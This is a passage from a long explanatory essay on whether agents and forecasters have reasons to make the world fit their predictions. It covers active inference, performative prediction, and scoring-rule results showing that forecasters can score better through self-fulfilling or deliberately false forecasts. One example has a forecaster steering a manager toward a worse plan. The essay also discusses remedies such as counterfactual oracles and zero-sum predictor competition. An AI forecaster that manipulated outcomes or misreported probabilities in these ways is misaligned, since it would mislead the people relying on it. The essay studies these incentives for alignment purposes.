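| Agent slow to learn | Finds no open route | Wears a shortcut straight to the target |

The quick learner in the changeable maze missed the shortcut because it had marked those squares as closed after one visit and never went back. The slow learner found the shortcut because it kept walking over closed squares until they opened, although its model didn't represent that its own walking opened them.

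The maze clearly came to suit the agent, but this gives little support to the idea that agents have a reason to make their environments suit them. Bruineberg and colleagues didn't tell the agents that walking changes the maze, since they wanted to see whether paths would emerge without planning. The rule they wrote for opening squares works the same way whatever the agent believes about a square. The maze came to fit the agent's preference for open squares rather than its map of which ones were open.

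In a longer run of 32 trials, the quick learner in a maze that barely changed had the lowest free energy. The quick learner in the changeable maze was always mildly surprised, because it kept altering the maze it was trying to predict. So by the theory's own measure, learning a stable world worked better than reshaping a changeable one. Only the slow learner seemed to benefit from a changeable maze, where its free energy gradually fell.

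### Wentworth's equivalence

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, reached a similar idea from information theory. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable states. If a model M gives state x the probability P(x | M), the best code for M uses −log₂ P(x | M) bits to describe x. Wentworth proved that, for the right choice of M, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average number of bits this code needs to describe the world.

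Take any utility function u over a finite set of states, and any positive number α. Define M by:

P(x | M) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all the states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Wentworth uses e instead of 2, which only rescales α.) Taking logarithms gives the length of each description, and averaging over the outcomes of a plan gives:

average description length = log₂ Z − α × expected utility

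Z and α are the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest expected utility always has the shortest average description.

Suppose the warehouse robot assigns a utility of 2 to a parcel that arrives on time, 1 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. With α = 1, M gives these outcomes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so their descriptions take 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. A route that delivers on time 99% of the time and loses the parcel otherwise has an expected utility of 1.98 and an average description length of 0.83 bits. A route that always delivers late has an expected utility of 1 and a description length of 1.81 bits.

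The average description length also equals the entropy of the outcomes plus their divergence from M. The robot is therefore both making the outcome more certain and making it resemble M, and these aims can conflict. If M gives warmth a probability of 0.9, a room that is always warm has an average description length of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.33 for a room that is warm 90% of the time, even though the second room matches M exactly.

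Wentworth removes the conflict by redescribing the world so that entropy is the same for every choice. If an agent can settle something by either flipping a coin or rolling a die, we can say that both always happen and the agent only decides which one counts. The agent then has only the divergence to minimise, which it does by making the world look like M. Wentworth suspected that Friston had already said this.

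Readers raised two objections. The first is that if utility has no upper limit, the probabilities in M may not add up to a finite number. Wentworth answered that one can still compare how many bits longer one description is than another. The second came from a reader, localdeity, who described a world of 100 bits in which an agent dislikes a random quarter of the states and is equally happy with the rest. Avoiding every state it dislikes narrows the world only to 99.58 bits, so "compression" may poorly describe what such an agent achieves. Neither objection refutes the equivalence for finite worlds.

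### Which model the world comes to match

A more serious limitation is that M is not a belief. The robot's M gives a lost parcel one chance in seven, but the robot loses far fewer than that, and it expects to lose none because its world model has no crates. If the robot wanted to lose parcels, the probabilities in M would be reversed, and the robot would be making the world resemble that M instead. Every utility function has an M, so the match between a successful agent's world and "its model" follows from how M is defined.

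The robot uses its world model in a different part of the calculation, to predict what each plan will lead to. That model contains no crates, so the robot expects the aisle route to take 0.81 bits when it actually takes 0.83. Wentworth's result gives the robot no reason to make the lower figure correct, beyond the ordinary reason that clearing the aisle gets more parcels delivered.

Active inference also separates the two. In the model that Bruineberg and colleagues use, preferred observations, the effects of actions and the link between states and observations are separate sets of numbers. The robot's preference for delivered parcels can stay fixed while it learns about crates. When the robot ranks plans by G, it uses its own beliefs about what actions do, so if it is certain there are no crates, it will see no benefit in a barrier. If it is unsure, the theory's emphasis on information gives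 it a reason to go and look.

The remaining argument for active inference is that free energy counts unmet preferences and mistakes about the world in one total, so a robot that keeps running into crates could reduce the total by putting up a barrier as well as by learning. Bruineberg and colleagues expect whichever is easier to change, the model or the world, to change more, so if the model is rigid and the world is compliant, the world should change more. Active inference therefore allows for reshaping the world and identifies when this is likely, but it doesn't show that a planner able to learn has any reason to prefer it.

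A defender can also point out that real agents don't keep a neutral model of the world separate from what they want, because their goals shape what they learn. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) starts from the fact that an organism can't model its whole environment. If it learns while pursuing its goals, it collects data mainly from the situations those goals lead it into. Its model can then be much simpler, but the model may also settle before the organism has tried anything better.

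*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much simpler such a model can be. In its example, a hidden state is either 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random, the other holds it in place, and the agent sees only a noisy reading of it. Predicting the effects of every possible sequence of actions requires a model with infinitely many states, because each further hold can produce new degrees of confidence about the hidden state. But if the agent never holds more than twice before resetting, a finite model that makes no predictions about a third hold can still predict everything that will actually happen.

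An agent with a model like this has a good reason to stick to its habits, since its predictions are reliable only there. It therefore has reason to avoid unfamiliar conditions and, as in Kirsh's case for maintenance, sometimes to reshape its environment, if restoring familiar conditions takes less effort than learning new ones. But a biased model doesn't by itself mean that an agent would make that choice.

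## The view that the incentive comes from being scored on predictions

Under active inference, every agent has a reason to make its predictions come true. A narrower view is that agents have this reason only when someone rewards them for accuracy. A forecaster whose forecasts affect events can then improve its score without learning anything new about the world. It can make a forecast that comes true because people believe it, or steer events so that later questions are easier to answer.

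For example, if the warehouse paid its forecaster for accurate forecasts on the staff-room screen, the forecaster would have a reason to announce "aisle clear at three" to get the staff to move their crates and make the forecast true.

### A forecast that changes the odds

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In its example, a bank expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

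They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on D(θ), the data its own use produces. This gives two standards for a good model:

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Changing the model also changes the data, and the comparison takes both changes into account.
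- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Here the data stay fixed while the models vary, so retraining would return the same model.

The standards can pick out different predictions even for a single yes-or-no event. Suppose that announcing a probability p gives the event a true probability of q = 0.2 + 0.7p. An announcement of 0 leaves the event with a 20% chance, and an announcement of 1 raises this to 90%. The forecaster knows all this. Its loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. On average this comes to:

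expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the error in the announcement. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the announcement were exactly right, and it is largest when q is one half.

| Announced p | True q | Error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
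| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

Only the announcement of 2/3 is a *fixed point*, a prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it. But announcing 1 gets the best score, with less than half the expected loss of announcing 2/3, because people's reaction to it makes the outcome much more certain and leaves the prediction only slightly wrong. Even announcing 0, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, has a lower expected loss than announcing 2/3.

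Perdomo and colleagues would call 2/3 stable and 1 optimal. A forecaster that ignores its own influence will drift towards the stable answer. If it starts at 0 and then always announces the frequency that followed its last announcement, it will announce 0.2, 0.34 and 0.44, and reach 0.65 after ten rounds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges like this if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

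They also proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under similar conditions. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, pointed out that stable models can still be far from optimal in performative risk, and developed methods for minimising that risk directly. Minimising it here means announcing a certainty that doesn't exist. That may suit a decision maker who only wants a low loss, but someone who wants to know how likely the event is would be worse off.

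### Why honest reports lose

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the highest expected score only by reporting what it believes. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which language models are trained on. Switching to the logarithmic score wouldn't make the forecaster honest in the example above. It would avoid announcing 1, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite, but its best report would be about 0.96, even though the true probability would then be 0.87.

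*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. A prediction is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probabilities that result from making it. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any prediction that gives every outcome some chance, forecasts can influence events in a way that makes this prediction the only fixed point but gives another prediction a higher score. This is true even if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the true probabilities.

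A second theorem shows that such cases are typical. It assumes that the scoring rule is twice differentiable and that the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a smooth, well-spread distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, no report that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is both optimal and a fixed point.

A small change to the honest forecast shows why. If the forecaster announces 0.68 instead of 2/3, the true probability becomes 0.676. The error adds only 0.000016 to the expected loss, while the event's lower uncertainty reduces it by 0.0032. A small departure from the honest forecast adds almost nothing to the loss through error, but its influence on the event reduces the loss in proportion to the size of the departure. This reduction disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if a slight shift in the true probability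 would make the event neither easier nor harder to predict. With squared error, the latter happens only at a probability of one half.

Both theorems concern a forecaster that knows how its reports affect events and chooses them to maximise its expected score. How far its report is from the truth depends on how much influence it has. For squared error and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the error is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from one half. If the slope in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.7, with the same fixed point, the best report would be 0.79 and the true probability 0.70. They also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10, where 0 means perfect accuracy. These were toy cases with linear influence, so the figure only roughly indicates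 how inaccurate real forecasts would be.

Requiring a forecaster to be honest may not determine its forecast, because there can be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and give a formula for how readers respond. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. Under squared error, 10% and 90% tie for the lowest expected loss of the three, 0.09, so a forecaster that had to be honest and cared only about its score would be indifferent between making a run 10% likely and making it 90% likely. If it could lie, it would score best under this formula by reporting that a run is certain, which would make one about 95% likely.

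### Making later questions easier

A forecaster that answers many questions can also gain by using one answer to make later questions easier to predict. Suppose someone asks the warehouse forecaster every hour whether the aisle will be clear, and the chance is one half as long as the aisle stays open. If the forecaster answers honestly, its expected loss is 0.25 each time. If it instead announces at noon that the aisle will certainly be blocked, its expected loss on that question rises to 0.5, but the staff give up on the aisle and close it from one o'clock onwards. Every later question then has a certain answer, so the forecaster recovers the extra loss on the next question and gains 0.25 on each one after that.

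This works only if the forecaster cares about later scores. A myopic forecaster has no reason to sacrifice accuracy at noon, but it could still announce 1 in the earlier example, because there the false report improves the score for that same report. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that even an AI predictor that myopically maximises accuracy has an incentive to choose predictions that bring about a stable, predictable outcome.

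### What language-model training rewards

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to guess the next word, or part of a word, in texts that already exist. The training process compares each guess with the actual text and then moves on to the next position, whatever the model guessed. The model therefore can't make the rest of the text easier to predict by making a bad guess early on. Training may lead the model to calculate things early that help with later guesses, but this affects only its internal calculations.

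Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this *postdiction* because the answer is fixed before the model guesses it. He contrasts it with training on real predictions, where a system might learn to manipulate the world as well as understand it. Abram Demski illustrated that danger with a parable about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. Byrnes adds that backpropagation, the usual training method, adjusts a model by tracing the intended calculation backwards from the loss, so it cannot trace effects that pass through the outside world. Trial and error, by contrast, would reinforce anything that lowered the measured loss.

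A predictor can still come to influence events without planning to. In an example from Byrnes, people secretly read a learner's guesses about share prices and act on them. Their actions often make a price rise when the learner has predicted a fall, while its predictions of a rise usually come true. The learner corrects itself after each surprise and gradually stops predicting falls. Ordinary error correction has removed its self-defeating predictions and left the self-fulfilling ones. One precaution Byrnes suggests is to tell the learner when people act on its guesses, so that it can take their actions into account.

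Pretraining on old text avoids this feedback, but it doesn't determine what a model will do once people start to rely on it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that historical data give a model no incentive to account for its own influence, because its predictions never affected those data. But the data also contain no cases in which its predictions would be expected to affect events but didn't, so training doesn't reward ignoring that influence either. Two models could therefore perform equally well in training even if only one of them would account for the effects of its predictions after release. The text does contain many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts change events, so a model could learn to reason this way too.

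Byrnes has a low-confidence hunch that a model trained this way would ignore its influence, because planning to affect the world would make the model more complicated without improving its guesses about text that can't change. But good guessing already requires abilities such as modelling the world and searching through strategies, and these might make planning possible without complicating the model further. Both positions rest on guesses about which model is simplest, so neither justifies much confidence.

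*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if its designers never train it to. The predictor might search through possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers might also train many models and keep those that score best, or market competition might have a similar effect. Whether ordinary training methods produce this behaviour has to be tested by experiment.

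Hubinger and colleagues worry about powerful predictors of this kind because highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones. They note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. If people refused to act on forecasts that looked catastrophic, this would only favour predictable futures that *look* good to whoever reads the forecast. People would also still act on some bad forecasts. Someone who reads that the stock market will fall does better to sell, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

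### Choosing a different scoring rule or training method

One possible remedy is a scoring rule under which lying loses the forecaster more points than it gains. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the forecaster's influence, such a rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes. But any rule that guarantees this must have stakes that vary enormously from one probability to another. A human expert might stand to win or lose millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half, and an AI system trained this way might be much worse at predicting some probabilities than others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a level that depends on how much influence the forecaster has.

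Using a model of yes-or-no predictions, Chan (2022) also found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that strictly proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan added audits of the forecaster to the model and constructed a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation in this extended model.

Another approach keeps the scoring rule but changes what the forecaster optimises. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that treat the current distribution of outcomes as fixed while improving the prediction, as in the retraining example that drifted towards 2/3. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to honest predictions and give the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point to another. A prediction market has a similar effect if each trader has little influence on the price.

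Forecasts can still influence outcomes after the incentive is removed. If the newspaper's AI repeatedly updates its forecast of a bank run to match what its last forecast caused, a forecast that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. A starting forecast just above 60% could therefore produce a run, even though the AI has no incentive to cause one.

### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

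In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only when a random event prevents people from seeing its answer, so the scored answer can't influence them. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the oracle gains nothing from how they react.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody has heard from it. Suppose an event has a 30% chance without a forecast, so the oracle's best answer is 0.3. If people read this and react as in the earlier example, the true probability becomes 0.41. The method works well when readers' reactions make little difference to the outcome, but a forecaster also has little to gain by manipulation in those cases. Byrnes also worries that an answer might influence the world through an unnoticed side channel even when nobody is supposed to see it.

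Hubinger and colleagues consider a related method, prompting a language model to predict a world where a random number generator has determined that people should ignore the model's output. They are pessimistic about it. The model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI system having tampered with the generator than to such an unusual event having happened by chance. Other AI systems might also try to predict what the model would have output and act on that, so its output could still affect the world without any person reading it. Hubinger and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about asking for predictions about worlds with no powerful AI systems.

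They also suggest asking only about times before the model existed, which its answers can't affect. That removes direct influence, provided the model correctly identifies the time in question as past. But it also limits what people can ask. And if a model's reasoning includes the premise that similar systems will make similar predictions, it might still output an answer that would be self-fulfilling for all of them.

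### Asking what would follow from each decision

Many forecasts influence events only because someone makes a decision after reading them. In that case, the forecaster can predict what would happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this example, distancing always prevents a wave of cases, and a wave always occurs without it. No single forecast can be correct, since a high one leads officials to prevent the cases and a low one lets them happen. But the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it.

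For this to work, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the decision. If people also stayed at home because the forecast frightened them, the prediction for "no distancing" would again affect its own accuracy. Boeken and colleagues proved that when we know only which variables influence which, this condition is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists.

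Scoring these forecasts can give the forecaster a reason to lie, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose that a manager chooses whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses A, and the expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance and gives an honest forecast for B, the manager chooses B, and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The forecaster has steered the manager to the worse plan because its result is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because the manager never tries plan A.

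Boeken and colleagues proved that an ordinary scoring rule can't prevent this incentive for every way the decision might depend on the forecast. The result applies to any rule, such as squared error, under which a slightly wrong answer to an easy question can score higher than a perfect answer to a hard one. They then describe several ways to change the score.

One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, so that it has no reason to recommend the wrong plan. If the best plan is better than the others by a known margin, adding a small bonus for accuracy can also give the forecaster reason to predict that plan's results honestly. This requires someone to specify how good each outcome is. Hubinger and colleagues observe that anyone who could do this would be building an agent rather than a predictor.

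A second method removes the reward for easy questions. In the loss formula above, uncertainty accounts for the whole of the honest forecaster's loss. If the forecaster paid only for its error, 2/3 would cost it nothing and 1 would cost it 0.01. The scorer doesn't know the true probability, but can estimate the error by observing several outcomes. For squared error, if a fraction m of n outcomes are successes, the estimate is:

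(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation. Two independent outcomes are enough to make the estimate right on average. If the forecaster announces 1 and the true probability is 0.9, the estimate is 1 when both outcomes are failures, which happens 1% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore 0.01, the correct value. But the method needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast, and in the conditional case it needs at least two for each decision that occurs. It would suit a forecast about thousands of loan applicants better than one about a single bank.

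A third method, from Chen and colleagues, is to choose randomly among all the options and give more weight to the scores for rarely chosen ones. This makes lying about any option risky, but the decision maker must be willing to occasionally take even terrible options.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors answer the same conditional questions and to reward each one with its own score minus the others' average. If a predictor makes the world easier to predict, every predictor's score improves by the same amount, so the gain cancels out.

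In the manager's problem, suppose one predictor claims plan A has a 20% chance of success while the other honestly says 50%. Under Hudson's *optimistic* decision rule, the manager relies on the more hopeful forecast for each plan and chooses A. The liar's expected loss is 0.34 and the honest predictor's is 0.25, so the liar ends up 0.09 behind. If both said 20%, the manager would choose B and neither would gain on the other. But this pair of lies would not be stable, because either predictor could get ahead by telling the truth about A.

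Hudson's main theorem extends this to two or more predictors. An *equilibrium* is a set of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker chooses the option they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that option. Hudson also proved that among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Such honesty is therefore unlikely to arise unless someone designs the scoring rule to produce it.

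The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. It also gives only weak incentives for honesty about options that nobody takes, since no outcome tests those forecasts. Hudson shows that some randomness in the decision can strengthen these incentives without requiring the decision maker to risk disastrous options. The options must also be specific enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence which dish the professor orders, so the prediction for each restaurant will be performative again.

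Hudson tested the method in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and the training process deliberately rewarded predictors for influencing the decision. Predictors trained without competition at first became more accurate across all actions, then became much less accurate as they steered the decision maker towards predictable choices. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. When predictors were trained in zero-sum competition, both their accuracy and the decision maker's results continued to improve.

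In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two differing predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. The predictions differed because Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network, so the result gives some evidence that the method works when predictions disagree. But this disagreement is much milder than disagreement between predictors with different information, and the environment was far simpler than the setting of any real decision.

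### When a planner has the same incentive

A planner usually gets its reward from outcomes, not from accurate predictions. If the warehouse robot predicted that a parcel would arrive late, it would gain nothing by delaying the parcel to make the prediction come true.

A planner doesn't gain this incentive just because it contains a model trained on prediction error. Byrnes has in mind an agent in which one part learns to predict and another chooses actions for reward. The part that chooses actions isn't rewarded for accurate predictions. The argument about scoring would apply if the designers combined the two objectives, for example by penalising prediction error in the reward that the planner maximises.

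Suppose the robot received a penalty of ten steps' worth of reward times the squared error of its prediction about the aisle. If a crate is there on 1% of trips and the model predicts none, the average penalty is 0.1 steps per trip. Correcting the model to predict a 1% chance would reduce the penalty only to 0.099, because even a perfect model can't predict which trips will have a crate. The barrier described earlier would eliminate the penalty. It breaks even after 250 trips through faster travel alone, but would do so after 167 if avoiding the penalty also counted. The penalty therefore gives the robot a reason to reshape the aisle that learning can't remove, and that reason would remain even if crates never delayed a delivery.

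## The view that a planner should correct its model, not the world

A penalty for prediction errors can give the warehouse robot a reason to reshape its aisle, but most planners have no such penalty. A sceptic can argue that an ordinary planner, which maximises only its reward, has no reason to make the world fit its predictions and should correct its model when the model is wrong.

### The case against reshaping

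The discounted return adds up rewards and has no term for prediction accuracy. Making a prediction come true would sometimes even lower the return. If the robot's model wrongly predicted a crate in a side aisle, dragging one there would make the prediction true but slow the robot down.

So making the world fit the model helps only where the model predicts better results than the robot would actually get, as it does in the main aisle. Clearing the crates from that aisle makes the prediction true and speeds up deliveries. But the robot gains only from the faster deliveries, and it would gain just as much from clearing the aisle if its model had included the crates all along.

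Some planners' calculations would leave out that gain. A *certainty-equivalent* planner treats its single best model as if it were true. Suppose crates block the aisle on 20% of trips, but the robot's model contains no crates, and a barrier that would keep them out takes 50 steps to put up. For 1,000 trips, the robot calculates that it will need 10,000 steps without the barrier and 10,050 with it, so it doesn't build one. The trips actually take about 14,000 steps without the barrier, about 3,950 more than if the robot had built it.

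The same robot would see no point in learning either. If it is certain that the aisle is clear, counting crates can't change its plans. It can see a gain from learning or from reshaping the world only if it allows that its model may be wrong. The sceptic argues that it can then consider both, and that learning will often take less work and disturb fewer people.

This argument doesn't apply to chance events that the model already includes. If the model correctly predicts a crate in the aisle on 20% of trips, even a planner that trusts it completely can work out that the barrier is worthwhile. The planner would then be making the world less random, which is different from making a false prediction come true.

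Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, describes a classic theorem by Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse about systems with linear dynamics and penalties that grow with the square of the error. In these systems, a controller can treat its estimate of the state as exact and still act optimally, provided that its actions can't affect how uncertain it will be later. Bar-Shalom and Tse also claimed the converse, but Derpich and Yüksel later found a counterexample.

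The warehouse doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The robot finds out about crates in an aisle mainly by going there, so its choice of route affects what it learns.

### What information is worth

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and describes earlier versions of the idea by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

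Suppose the robot will make 100 trips, and it thinks that crates are equally likely to block the aisle on 20% of trips or on 1%. It can put up the barrier or leave the aisle alone. These are the total steps it expects, including the 50 for the barrier:

| | Crates on 20% of trips | Crates on 1% of trips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 1,400 | 1,020 | 1,210 |
| Barrier | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
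| Better choice once it knows the rate | 1,050 | 1,020 | 1,035 |

If the robot has to decide at once, it should build the barrier, and it will take 1,050 steps on average. If it can find out the crate rate first, it will build the barrier only when crates are common, and its average will fall to 1,035. The robot should therefore use at most 15 steps to find out the rate.

Good's proof generalises this comparison. Let f(j, k) be the expected utility of act j after the evidence comes out as k, multiplied by the probability of k. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each k and then add up the results. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for every k. The first total can never be smaller:

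Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Evidence has no value if the same act is best whatever the evidence shows. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that it also has no value to an agent that is already certain what it will show. The certainty-equivalent robot has this certainty, so it would decline to count the crates if counting took even one step.

The theorem supports the sceptic less than it may seem to. It gives the robot a reason to look before it acts, but the robot can still choose to put up the barrier after looking, and in the example it does so half the time.

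The theorem also relies on several assumptions. Observing something must not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a robot that can only estimate the crate rate as between 1% and 20%. Evidence is also seldom free, since a robot can't deliver parcels while it is counting crates.

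### Caution and probing

An agent that learns by acting has to decide how much to risk for the sake of information. The control theorist Feldbaum called this problem *dual control* in 1960–61, because a controller has to both direct a system and probe it to find out how it responds. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates it with what machine-learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning. Certainty-equivalent controllers don't explore, so they learn only what their ordinary actions happen to reveal.

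*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) divides the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost the controller would expect if its estimates were exactly right. The *caution* term is the cost of uncertainty that the controller can't remove, though its actions can make that uncertainty more or less harmful. The *probing* term is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. It can reduce that uncertainty by acting now in ways that give it information.

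They compared several controllers on a small problem with two steps:

next x = a·x + b·u + c + noise

The controller chooses u to keep x near zero, while the constant c pushes x away. The values of a and c are known, but b, the effect of the controller's own action, is uncertain. The objective also penalizes large actions.

In one case, the certainty-equivalent controller's first action was 2.53, but the best first action was 1.63. Because b was uncertain, a large action might have made things worse, and that risk outweighed the benefit of learning. The controller's average loss was 18.16, about 5% above the optimum.

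In another case, the controller's best estimate of b was zero, suggesting that its actions had no effect. The certainty-equivalent controller therefore did nothing, learned nothing about b and had an average cost of 24.10. The best first action was 1.67. That action was wasted effort according to the estimate, but it revealed b, so the controller could choose its second action well, which reduced the average cost to 17.60.

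Caution mattered more than probing in the other six of the seven cases. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method, which balances the two, did worse than the certainty-equivalent controller in one case. They thought this was partly because the problem was short, which left little time to use new information, and partly because the simpler controllers usually learned about b by accident. The sceptic therefore can't assume more learning is always better, even for a planner that accounts for uncertainty in its model.

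The best balance is also hard to calculate. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes the optimal solution as computationally intractable and notes that many approximations start with a cautious controller and add some probing. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) derives an explicit rule for one class of systems. The controller acts as if its best estimate were true when the evidence for it is strong enough, and otherwise adds randomness to its actions to learn more.

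Sometimes an agent can learn best by changing its surroundings. In an example from Corva, an agent's sensor becomes noisier as the agent moves away from a particular point. The agent's next observation provides about 0.55 nats of information if it stays at that point, but only 0.17 if it moves two units away. Corva compares choosing a good position to walking closer to a sign. An active inference agent might also switch on a light, which changes the world to help the agent correct its model rather than to avoid correcting it.

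### When reshaping still wins

A robot that knows its model may be wrong can compare the costs of its options. Suppose a failed trip costs 10, and crates cause 10% of trips to fail. The robot can choose only one of these responses:

- Doing nothing costs an average of 1 per trip.
- Taking a detour costs 0.7 per trip.
- Learning when and where crates tend to appear costs 20 once and reduces failures to 4%, or 0.4 per trip.
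- Fixing the crates in place beside the aisle, so that they can't end up in it, costs 80 once and reduces failures to 1%, or 0.1 per trip.

The total costs depend on how many trips the robot will make:

| Trips | Do nothing | Detour | Learn | Fix the crates in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 40 | 85 |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 280 | 180 | 120 |

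Learning saves 0.3 per trip compared with the detour, so it makes up its cost of 20 after about 67 trips. Fixing the crates in place saves a further 0.3 per trip but costs 60 more than learning, which takes 200 trips to make up. The detour therefore has the lowest total cost below about 67 trips, learning from there to 200, and fixing the crates in place above 200. Doing nothing never has the lowest total cost, but a certainty-equivalent robot with no crates in its model would choose it, because its model predicts that no trips will fail.

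Reshaping the world costs less in the long run because learning still leaves a 4% failure rate, and the robot can't observe anything that would help it predict those failures. If learning could also reduce failures to 1%, it would cost 60 less than fixing the crates in place, however many trips the robot made.

A robot also has more reason to reshape the world when relearning takes a lot of effort. Suppose people change where they leave crates every 100 trips, and the robot needs another 20 units of effort each time to learn their new habits. If the crates stay put once the robot has fixed them in place, reshaping will take the least total effort after about 133 trips instead of 200.

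As with the barrier, the robot will reshape only if it also looks far enough ahead, which here requires a discount factor above 0.995 per trip. At 0.99, its effective horizon is 100 trips, so it will choose to learn even if it is going to work in the warehouse for decades.

If the robot could combine the options, the order would also matter. Once it has improved its model, fixing the crates in place will save only another 0.3 per trip, so it needs 267 more trips to make up for the 80 that fixing them takes. An agent that has already improved its model therefore has less reason to change the world.

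These thresholds depend only on the penalties in the robot's reward. Suppose fixing the crates in place inconveniences the staff by the equivalent of 0.3 per trip. If the robot's reward included this inconvenience, reshaping would carry the same penalty per trip as learning and would never make up for its higher initial penalty. A robot whose reward omits the inconvenience will still reshape after 200 trips.

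### Less chance, or a false prediction made true

In the example, learning prevents six of every ten failures, so those six came from the robot's ignorance. The other four are due to chance, at least given what the robot can observe. Someone who knew the staff's plans for the day might predict some of them, so a better sensor or a shared timetable could let the robot learn to predict some too.

Fixing the crates in place removes most of both kinds of failure, but it is better than learning only because it reduces chance. A planner that already knew the exact probability of every crate would have the same reason to fix them, as long as it knew what fixing them would achieve and had a long enough future for the benefit to outweigh the effort. The reason therefore doesn't depend on errors in the planner's model, and it has nothing to do with making the world fit that model.

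Making a false prediction come true is harder to justify, because the robot has to suspect that its model is wrong and know enough about the error to decide what to change. For example, it can't deliberately keep crates out of the aisle unless it knows that they end up there. By then it has already done much of what it takes to correct its model, and the sceptic can fairly ask why it doesn't finish the correction.

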